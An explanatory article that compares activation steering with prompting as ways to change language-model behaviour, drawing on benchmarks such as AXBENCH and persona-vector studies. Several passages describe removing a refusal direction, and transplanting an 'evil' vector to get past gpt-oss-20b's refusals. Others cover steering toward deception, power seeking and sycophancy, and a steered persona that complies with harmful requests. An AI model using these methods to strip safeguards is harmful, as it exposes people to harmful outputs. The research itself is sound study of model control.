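# When activation steering outperforms prompting

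## What steering and prompting do, and when one can be said to beat the other

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Prompting, which is older and far more common, changes the model's behavior by putting instructions or examples in the text it receives. Either can make a chatbot more formal, less flattering or more likely to bring up weddings, so anyone who wants such a change has to choose between them.

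Prompting usually outperforms steering in direct comparisons such as *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts on two small Google models. Steering seems to do better in some narrower settings, for instance with trained habits that persist when the prompt forbids them. The disagreement over which works better is partly about evidence and partly about what counts as beating a prompt, which depends on how each technique works.

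### Editing a model while it runs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running vector at each token position as the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its values at a given layer are among the model's activations.

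Since layers only add, whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. That is what makes steering possible. If h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and token, the basic edit is

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction that corresponds to the behavior, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the behavior, and a negative α pushes it away. The remaining layers then process h′ as they would any other vector.

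In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed the steering vector v from a single pair of prompts by subtracting a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". When they added v to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

One pair gives a noisy direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. They took multiple-choice questions, appended the answer letter that matched a behavior or the letter that opposed it, and recorded the activations at that letter. The result is a difference of means:

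v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

The first term averages the activations from n₊ texts with the behavior, and the second averages those from n₋ texts without it. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, ideally leaving only the behavior.

Steering vectors can be made in several ways, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Its own method uses about 50 pairs of prompts and takes the activations at the last prompt token, before the model has answered. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the injection procedure the same on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied only the texts and tokens used to make the vector. Vectors from the last token of an instruction to show the behavior succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that already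 showed it. A poor steering result may therefore reflect how the vector was made rather than a weakness of steering in general.

To suppress a behavior, one can use a negative coefficient. The alternative is to remove the direction altogether, by subtracting the projection of h onto v:

h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. In a toy model with two-dimensional vectors, suppose v = (1, 0) and two tokens have h = (3, 4) and h = (1, 4). Steering with α = −2 turns them into (1, 4) and (−1, 4), so the first token keeps some of the behavior's component and the second ends up with a component in the opposite direction. Projection removal turns both into (0, 4).

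In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues removed one direction at every layer and token position, and chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests refused fewer of them. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that the method's strength can't be adjusted, because it always sets the component along that direction to zero. It also reports that the resulting vector may not represent anything meaningful in the model, and that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under the method.

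Steering also requires choosing a layer and a set of tokens to edit. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared four placements and looked for the coefficient at which most outputs began to break down. On Gemma-2B-IT that coefficient was 3 when they edited all tokens, 5 when they edited all prompt tokens, and 50 when they edited only the last prompt token or only the output. On Llama 2 7B Chat the corresponding figures were 3, 5 and 80. A coefficient of 10 can therefore be harmless or ruin most outputs, depending on which tokens are edited.

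### The prompts that steering has to beat

Prompting also covers several methods, and how well steering compares depends heavily on which one it is tested against. The usual comparison is with a system prompt, instructions that the developer normally places before the conversation. Few-shot prompting instead puts worked examples of the wanted behavior into the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tried it early on, found it weaker than system prompts for the behaviors they studied, and dropped it from their comparison.

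Wu and colleagues had another language model write a prompt for each concept. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did the same and also tested a fixed template. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the model-written prompts raised the concept's presence in the answers by 0.96 on a two-point scale and lowered relevance to the user's question by 0.11. The template raised the concept's presence by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. A steering method with results between those two would beat the template but not the model-written prompts.

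Automatic prompt optimization generates many candidate prompts, scores each on practice questions and keeps the best, so the prompt is tuned roughly the way a steering coefficient is. Both benchmarks instead have a model write one prompt, which is a weaker baseline to compare steering against.

A soft prompt is a few vectors that engineers train by gradient descent and place before the vectors of the real text, with the model's weights frozen. The learned vectors need not match any words. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) classes the method with fine-tuning rather than with prompting. That seems right for this comparison, because nobody can type a soft prompt into a chat window. If a soft prompt performs as well as a steering vector, a written prompt still may not.

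### What "outperforms" has to mean

Steering outperforms prompting if it gives better results on the same model, for the same target behavior, after both methods have been tuned and their side effects counted. A fair comparison also includes what access each method needs.

Some of the best-known early evidence does not meet this standard. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers matching each of seven behaviors. In their results, a vector alone scored higher than a system prompt alone on four behaviors, including hallucination (0.78 against 0.52), and the prompt scored higher on the other three, including refusal (0.95 against 0.86). But these figures come from a coefficient of 1 for every behavior, with no search for the best one, and from single-letter answers, which can't reveal a loss in prose quality. Their main finding was that, for most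 behaviors, adding a vector to a prompt had a larger effect than the prompt alone. That finding concerns whether the two methods combine well, not which is stronger.

Longer answers need a score that registers damage as well as effect. Wu and colleagues had a language model judge each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

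3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and Yang and colleagues, who use the same formula, set it to zero whenever any of the three scores is zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the target is to mention the sea and the judge can give fractional scores. The steered answer mentions the sea throughout but barely addresses the user's question and reads awkwardly, so it gets 2.0 for concept, 0.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency. Its overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (0.5 + 2 + 1), or 0.86. The prompted answer gets 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, for an overall score of 1.58. The steered answer scores far lower overall even though it expresses the concept more strongly. An ordinary average would give 1.17 and 1.60, a much smaller gap, because it lets a high score make up for a low one.

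Now suppose we apply the same vector with a lower coefficient, and the steered answer scores 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7. Its overall score rises to 1.44, and most of the gap disappears. A comparison at one arbitrary strength is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

The formula weights its three scores equally, although someone trying to suppress a dangerous behavior might gladly accept clumsy prose. It also gives full marks to a fluent, relevant answer that is false. Yang and colleagues therefore measured a wider set of side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. On Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, some recent steering methods beat the model-written prompts on the harmonic mean. But when the researchers averaged eleven side effects, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also doing more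 damage. Weighting all eleven equally is also a choice, but the reversal is a good reason to check which side effects were left out of any comparison that steering wins.

The damage from steering can also vary with the target behavior, so finding little damage with one behavior is weak evidence about another. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one steering method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 16 percentage points when the target was honesty and about 4 points when it was compassion.

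Tuning can also make steering look better than it is, if researchers pick the best of many settings and report its score on the same questions they used to pick it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied a stricter version to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Raj chose coefficients that kept losses on three capability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested them unchanged on new questions.

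The changes in behavior carried over very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of questions. Staying within the capability budget was harder. With a budget of 1 point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the budget on the new data. The share was 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Some of those failures probably occurred because the test is strict, requiring the bottom of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget. Even so, a claim that steering barely reduces capability deserves more suspicion than a claim that it changes behavior.

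Steering requires recording and changing a model's activations, which in practice limits it to open-weight models and to developers working on their own models. A customer who reaches a model through an ordinary text interface can write a system prompt but usually cannot steer. For those who do have access, making a steering vector takes little compute, because a difference of means involves no training. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor to make one.

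### Three kinds of advantage

The strongest claim for steering is that it can produce some results that no prompt can. Turner and colleagues raised this possibility with a thought experiment about a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model might have the abilities needed to write eloquent mathematics, but nothing in its training text was both eloquent and mathematical. Perhaps no prompt would make it combine the two, while an edit to its activations might activate both abilities at once. Testing prompts can hardly establish such a claim, because an untried prompt might still work, so the claim needs an argument that covers every possible prompt.

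A more modest claim is that prompts can produce the trait, but less strongly than steering, less evenly, or with more damage to the rest of the answer. A comparison that meets the conditions above is enough to support this claim. The result applies only to the models and prompts tested, and a better prompt can overturn it.

Even when a prompt works, a developer may also object that its instruction can be exposed. The instruction is part of the text, so the model may mention it in an answer or a user may get the model to reveal it. A judge who sees only the answers can miss this problem entirely. A prompt and a vector could both score 1.58, and a developer who needs to keep the instruction hidden would still have a reason to prefer the vector. To support that preference, researchers have to measure exposure directly, for example by counting how often the model's answers reveal the instruction.

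## The case for prompting as the stronger method

The case for prompting starts with chat models' extensive training in following written instructions. A prompt can draw on everything the model has learned about reading a request and applying it to the question at hand. It also needs no access to activations. Zhengxuan Wu, the lead author of AXBENCH, argues this way in the essay *On representation steering* (2025). The essay advises researchers to start with a prompting baseline, and to stop claiming that steering takes few resources without working out how many a prompt takes.

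A prompt adds little memory use or computation in a long conversation. The model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read, so a prompt's share of that memory is its share of the text. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which reused AXBENCH, prompts written by GPT-4o-mini averaged 93 tokens, which is 2.3% of a 4,096-token context but 18% of a 512-token one. According to Wu's essay, the extra computation is well under 1% once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. A steering vector takes even less memory, but someone has to store it and build it into the software that runs the model. Wu concedes that users can override a prompt with text of their own, and points to vectors trained with a method called RePS as more robust to this.

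### What AXBENCH measured

AXBENCH takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many features are active mainly on one kind of text, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Language models had already written short descriptions of the features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B-it and two in Gemma-2-9B-it.

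The training set for each concept contained 72 answers from GPT-4o-mini that worked the concept in and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model without it. The difference of means is calculated directly from these two sets. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, uses gradient descent to train a single direction that makes the answers containing the concept more likely. The sparse autoencoder method needs no examples, because it steers with the feature that the concept's description came from.

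The prompt needed no examples either, because a language model wrote it from the concept's description. The prompt asked for the concept in every answer, even where it seemed out of context. The researchers placed the prompt before each of ten everyday requests, and GPT-4o-mini gave each answer an overall score out of 2. Five people also rated 30 answers each. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's, so GPT-4o-mini is about as reliable a judge as a person, but only moderately reliable on a single answer.

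| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
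| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompts scored between two and seven times as high as differences of means. Only the trained methods came close to prompting, and they did so only on the smaller model. On the larger model, prompting's score was almost half again as high, while ReFT-r1's best score stayed the same. One would expect this if prompts benefit from a model that follows instructions better.

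A direction can track a concept well and still be a poor way to make the model write about it. When Wu and colleagues used the same weak steering vectors to detect concepts in text, the difference of means ranked a passage with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted language model did.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute much of the sparse autoencoders' poor performance to bad labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their posts by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They then discarded features with little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B-it, features from several forums steered about as well as AXBENCH's LoRA baseline, which scored around 0.6.

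This is a real improvement on 0.19, but part of it probably comes from easier concepts. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than most of the original descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. The LoRA figure, by contrast, comes from the original concepts. Prompting stayed ahead throughout, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

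### Why a constant vector should struggle

The basic edit adds the same αv whatever the user asked. Suppose that producing some behavior on question i requires a change of s + qᵢ in the activations, where s is common to all questions and qᵢ is specific to one. A difference of means over n examples then gives, at best,

v = s + (1/n) Σ qᵢ

If the qᵢ point in many directions, they mostly cancel and leave s. That may be enough for an instruction like "mention the sea". But for "name the capital of whatever country the user brings up", nearly all the important information is in qᵢ, so the steering vector doesn't contain it. Steering will probably fail in this case, though it could still work because later layers can respond to the same vector differently on different questions.

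Steering has a similar problem with structure. An answer in three sections needs headings at only three points, but a constant vector pushes toward headings at every token. If the vector is averaged from examples with two, three and five sections, it also doesn't specify how many sections to write.

Steering for several conditions at once adds interference between the vectors. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, adding both with a coefficient of 4 moves the activations 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 along each vector, 50% farther than intended. Reducing one coefficient to compensate weakens that vector's behavior. A prompt can state the two conditions in separate sentences and specify that the second applies only to medical questions.

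In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering with prompting on format instructions from IFEval, a benchmark that uses a script to check whether the model complied. Five of the twelve instruction types take an argument, such as a number of sections. On Gemma-2-9B-it, a trained constant vector at one layer produced the right format 13.4% of the time, against 11.4% with no steering and 85.7% with the instruction in the prompt. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the figures were 10.7% with the vector, 10.6% with no steering and 66.8% with the prompt.

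Constant vectors did much better when the researchers trained one for every layer. They reached 50.4% on the 9B model, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct they beat the prompt, 69.2% to 61.8%. So the problem is worst for steering with a single vector at a single layer, which is the simplest kind and the kind AXBENCH mostly tested.

### The methods that caught up

By mid-2026 several steering methods had matched or passed prompting on AXBENCH, mostly by giving up the single constant vector. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network that generates a vector from a description of the concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called FLAS that moves each activation in three small steps, each depending on the concept, the current activation and the preceding tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte's method learns to imitate the changes a prompt makes inside the model, which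 are large at some tokens and negligible at others.

| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompt imitation, all layers | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |

FLAS gives some support to the argument against constant vectors. Its pushes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a constant vector would give 1. When Jin and colleagues cut its three steps to one, the 2B model's score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837, which was still above the prompt's score.

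The lead on the 9B model is less certain. It is only 0.022 for new concepts, and the two scores come from different sets of concepts. AXBENCH's list of held-out concepts was not public, so Jin and colleagues drew 100 of their own and took prompting's score from earlier work. The 0.25 margin on the 2B model is probably too large to be explained by a difference in concepts.

FLAS also requires much more training than a vector that takes five minutes to compute. It adds 98 million trained parameters to the 2B model and 255 million to the 9B model, and it was trained on about 16,000 concepts. A version trained on 1,900 concepts still performed worse than the prompt.

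### The price of a stronger effect

A method can score high on AXBENCH even if it makes answers much less relevant to the question, because an answer without the concept scores zero however good it is otherwise. A method that forces the concept into more answers can gain more from avoiding zeros than it loses in relevance. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues reran the new methods on 50 concepts with Gemma-2-2B-it. FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 and prompt imitation raised it by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But FLAS lowered relevance by 0.67 and prompt imitation lowered it by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

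Yang and colleagues' broader finding, that no steering method had both a stronger effect and less total damage than the prompt, does not depend on weighting the eleven side effects equally. It held in more than 99.8% of a million random weightings on both Gemma models. When the weightings were concentrated on a few side effects, it held in 89% of them on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage therefore has some chance of finding a steering method that beats the prompt on both effect and damage.

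Prompts also carried over better to other languages. The researchers built each method with English data, then asked the questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score and prompt imitation kept 92%, while the difference of means kept 46% and FLAS 43%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on AXBENCH with a minimum score for fluency and relevance. Once that minimum rose past 1.2 out of 2, the steering scores fell sharply, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

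The damage is easiest to see on questions with right answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a tool called Auto Steer that turned a phrase such as "be funny" into a set of edits. It generated examples with and without the behavior, found sparse autoencoder features that separated them, and chose a value for each feature. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) applied Auto Steer to 14 behaviors while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, and compared it with a prompt that simply stated the behavior.

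| | Behavior (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Auto Steer had the larger effect on behavior but seriously harmed everything else. Steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 25%. This evidence for prompting is weaker than it looks, because the prompts preserved the 70B model's accuracy partly by barely changing its behavior. Auto Steer also ran only at its automatically selected strength, and a gentler setting might have done less harm.

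An earlier, smaller test, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, found prompts at least as effective as Auto Steer on most behaviors. One story about a magical forest, steered toward creativity, began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". On the 70B model, having a Llama model pick features from a list worked better than Auto Steer, so some of Auto Steer's failure probably comes from how it selects features.

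### What AXBENCH leaves out

AXBENCH's steering task tests how well each method adds a concept that someone has already described in words. Prompting should be at its strongest here, because the prompt's writer sees the same description that the judge later scores against, while a difference of means has to recover the concept from examples. The task doesn't test whether a method can stop a trained habit, set an intermediate strength, or produce a style that people can recognize but not describe, so a win on AXBENCH is little evidence of how well a method does these things.

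The concepts are also an odd sample. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that features from sparse autoencoders are often very fine-grained, and that AXBENCH samples its test questions at random instead of designing them for each concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the concept descriptions lean toward particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection matters if the aim is to learn what a model's features represent. For someone choosing a method, though, that training is a good reason to use a prompt.

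The plain vector also does worse than prompting when the targets are character traits rather than topics. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. On a 100-point scale, the plain vector, a difference of means applied at one layer, reached average trait scores of 29 on Llama-3.2-3B, 30 on Llama-3.1-8B and 35 on Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts reached 92, 96 and 72. Their own method, applied at every layer, did slightly better than the prompts on the two Llama models and clearly better on Qwen, at 84.

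AXBENCH's models are also small, and it is hard to say whether that favors prompting or steering. Prompting gained far more than ReFT-r1 from the move to 9 billion parameters, which suggests that prompting's lead could grow. But Auto Steer's accuracy was 13 points below the prompt's on the 70B Llama model and 20 points below on the 8B model, so steering may also reduce accuracy less in larger models.

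## The case that steering wins for some kinds of behavior

An instruction in a prompt changes the answer only if the model interprets it as intended, treats any factual claims in it as true, and follows it. Each of these steps can fail. A model asked to be "a little wistful" may write melodrama. A model told that it is serving a real customer may still answer as if it were being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. A model told to make up facts may refuse because its developer trained it not to. A steering vector should avoid these failures because it changes the activations from which the model computes its answer, instead of giving the model text to interpret.

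If this is right, steering should beat prompting where a model misinterprets instructions, treats them as unreliable or refuses to follow them. It should do worse where the answer needs facts or a structure that the steering vector doesn't contain. Researchers can check these predictions one behavior at a time.

### From activation addition to persona vectors

Turner and colleagues called their technique activation addition. Unlike earlier methods, it didn't need gradient descent to find each vector. They suspected that language models have abilities nobody knows how to bring out, which they called an "elicitation overhang", and hoped editing activations would reach some of them.

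Some of their examples on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, fit the argument well. They subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". When they added the resulting vector, the model used "the Vatican" to continue a sentence about people flocking to see the tower. The prompt didn't have to convince the model that the tower had moved. But a vector made from a rule about shouting after every use of the word "goose" produced garbled text. The researchers showed the most compelling of three completions for each success, so these examples illustrate the argument but don't test it.

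Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds of pairs, and Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the process for character traits in *Persona Vectors*. Their pipeline starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. As Heyman and Vandeputte ran it, a language model writes five instructions that elicit the trait, five that elicit its opposite, and 20 training questions. The model to be steered answers each question ten times under each instruction, producing 1,000 answers meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show its opposite. Judges discard answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behavior. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two remaining sets. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) applied the pipeline unmodified.

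This method depends on prompting. If the model refuses every instruction to show a trait, there are no answers to average, so the method can't produce a vector.

### Fifty behaviors on one model

The most direct test of the argument comes from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, now titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*. They compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviors in five categories:

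- personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism
- misaligned behaviors, such as deception and power seeking
- persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates
- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing
- style cues, such as capital letters and double spacing

Each behavior had five prompts meant to elicit it and five meant to elicit opposite or neutral behavior. Each prompt was combined with 20 questions, and a difference of means at layer 15 was calculated from the resulting 200 examples. The prompting baseline was a single template, "You are [persona description]", followed by the question. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on trait expression, coherence and relevance.

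| Average trait score | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Style cues varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than the baseline for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Sycophancy affects how a model answers almost anything, so the same vector can work for every question. To play Marie Curie, a model needs to bring up Warsaw when asked about her childhood and radium when asked about her work, and averaging tends to cancel such details. Steering scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting on identities such as Curie and "doctor".

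In tests of steering coefficients from 1 to 20, trait expression rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily toward zero. Trait expression probably fell because the text became too incoherent for a judge to detect traits such as flattery.

Bas and Novak found that about 10 examples were enough to find a vector's direction, but vectors made from 100 or more could be used at higher coefficients. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets peaked at low coefficients, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the coefficient rose. This is consistent with sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when n independent examples are averaged. Going from 10 examples to 100 cuts the noise by a factor of about 3.2. Since the coefficient multiplies the noise along with the signal, it can be about 3.2 times higher before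 it adds the same amount of noise to the activations.

The separation between the positive and negative examples didn't predict which behaviors would steer well. Its correlation with the average trait score was −0.045, so a developer has to try a vector to find out whether it works.

### How much of the result holds up

Steering did not outperform prompting overall when side effects were counted. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, 78.6 with prompted Llama and 82.4 with a prompted GPT model. These averages combine all the categories, so steering toward personality traits may have done less harm than steering toward public figures. They may also include steering coefficients that nobody would choose in practice. Still, steering's lead of two or three points in trait score is small compared with these losses in coherence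 and relevance.

Heyman and Vandeputte avoided this problem by comparing methods at equal coherence, and found that prompts far outscored the standard persona vector. Even when they let the coherence of the steered output fall to 80 out of 100, the vector averaged only 49.8 across evil, sycophancy and hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while prompts averaged 95.7.

Heyman and Vandeputte's prompts were also better than Bas and Novak's template, because the pipeline wrote them for each trait. This matters most for hallucination, where Bas and Novak report that steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting, so their prompt must have scored below 40. But if Heyman and Vandeputte's prompts averaged 95.7 over three traits, none can have scored below 87. The judges and questions differed, but most of the 60-point gain probably comes from a weak prompt. A model told that it is someone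 who hallucinates may still answer accurately. Outright refusals may explain less of the gap, since Bas and Novak treated them as missing rather than as zeros.

The hallucination result could also account for the whole lead on misaligned behaviors. Suppose the category contains ten behaviors and the 60 points for hallucination are relative to the prompted Llama model. An average lead of 1.9 is 19 points in total, so steering would have trailed prompting by at least 41 points in total across the other nine behaviors. That would count against the argument that steering should do especially well on behaviors that models are trained to avoid. This is hard to check because the chart of individual behaviors labels the Llama baseline as Llama 2 70B, which is not the model Bas and Novak steered.

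The study's coefficient experiment and main comparison also conflict. In the coefficient experiment, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower and declined sooner. But in the main comparison, personality traits scored far above archetypes. The low score for archetypes in the main comparison may therefore depend partly on the coefficient. Public figures scored poorly in both experiments.

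How well steering works may also depend on the layer. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for every behavior, a choice they took from earlier work. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* used layer 16 for sycophancy and hallucination in a Llama model of the same size, so layer 15 is probably close to ideal for those traits. Steering toward personas such as a pirate or a physicist might work better at another layer, as Bas and Novak acknowledge.

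Even so, steering's losses are more credible than its wins. A crude prompt can make prompting look worse than it is. A better prompt could easily reverse steering's lead of 2 or 3 points on dispositions, and would probably widen its 38-point deficit on public figures. Steering at a better layer might narrow that deficit, but it would have to help a great deal to close it.

Stronger vectors can beat good prompts on dispositions. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant vector for every layer to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes in the activations. At equal coherence, these vectors scored higher than prompting on Llama-3.2-3B (95.8 against 91.5) and Qwen2.5-7B (83.6 against 71.6), but lower on Llama-3.1-8B (91.3 against 95.7). On format instructions, constant vectors at every layer lost to prompting on three of four models. Bas and Novak describe roughly the same split, but these vectors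 damaged the answers much less. The trait vectors were trained using answers that prompts had successfully produced, so an inability to follow the instructions can't explain why the vectors won.

Steering may also work for some kinds of structure. When Heyman and Vandeputte excluded format instructions that take an argument, such as a number of sections, one version of their prompt-imitation method beat prompting on three of the four models. Results also depend on the steering method. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an earlier comparison in which one kind of vector was best at shifting high-level behavior and another was best at fine-grained tasks.

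### Whether steering gets around refusal

If steering works without the model's compliance, it should produce behavior that the model refuses to show when prompted. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested persona vectors for 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models don't normally show, including exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. It barely changed traits that they already show strongly, such as resourcefulness when carrying out tasks. The study didn't compare steering with prompting, so these results don't show that steering works better.

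When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to produce the examples needed to build a steering vector. Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned version that did produce them and added it to the original model, whose answers then averaged as high as 61.6 out of 100 for evil. The spread around that average was 44 points, so the vector seems to have worked very well on some answers and hardly at all on others. Many of the remaining refusals began in the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, where it identified that it was moving toward harmful content and changed direction.

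This is good evidence that a vector can produce behavior that a model refuses to show when instructed. It doesn't show that every prompt would fail, because the study used a standard set of instructions and didn't search for one that works. The method also needed a closely related model that did comply.

The turn back in the chain of thought points to a more general limit on steering. Although the model doesn't read the vector, it can react to the text it has written under the vector's influence. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward topics unrelated to the user's question. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward body positions. The model began by writing about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant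 explanation.

Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of its steered answers, and the four smaller Llama and Gemma models did so in less than 1%. Telling the 70B model in the prompt to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The restarts seem to be largely a reaction to the off-topic text, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. Resistance may be rarer when the steered behavior fits the question, as flattery often does, because the model then has less to detect.

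Bypassing the model's interpretation of a prompt also has a drawback, because the model can infer things from a description that a vector doesn't contain. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared the same personas set by system prompt and by steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a system prompt described a cooperative persona, the model politely refused harmful requests. When steering produced the persona, the model complied, and was more thorough than usual. With a disorganized persona, the model complied under the system prompt and refused under steering. The vectors had apparently changed the model's willingness to help or refuse along with its personality traits.

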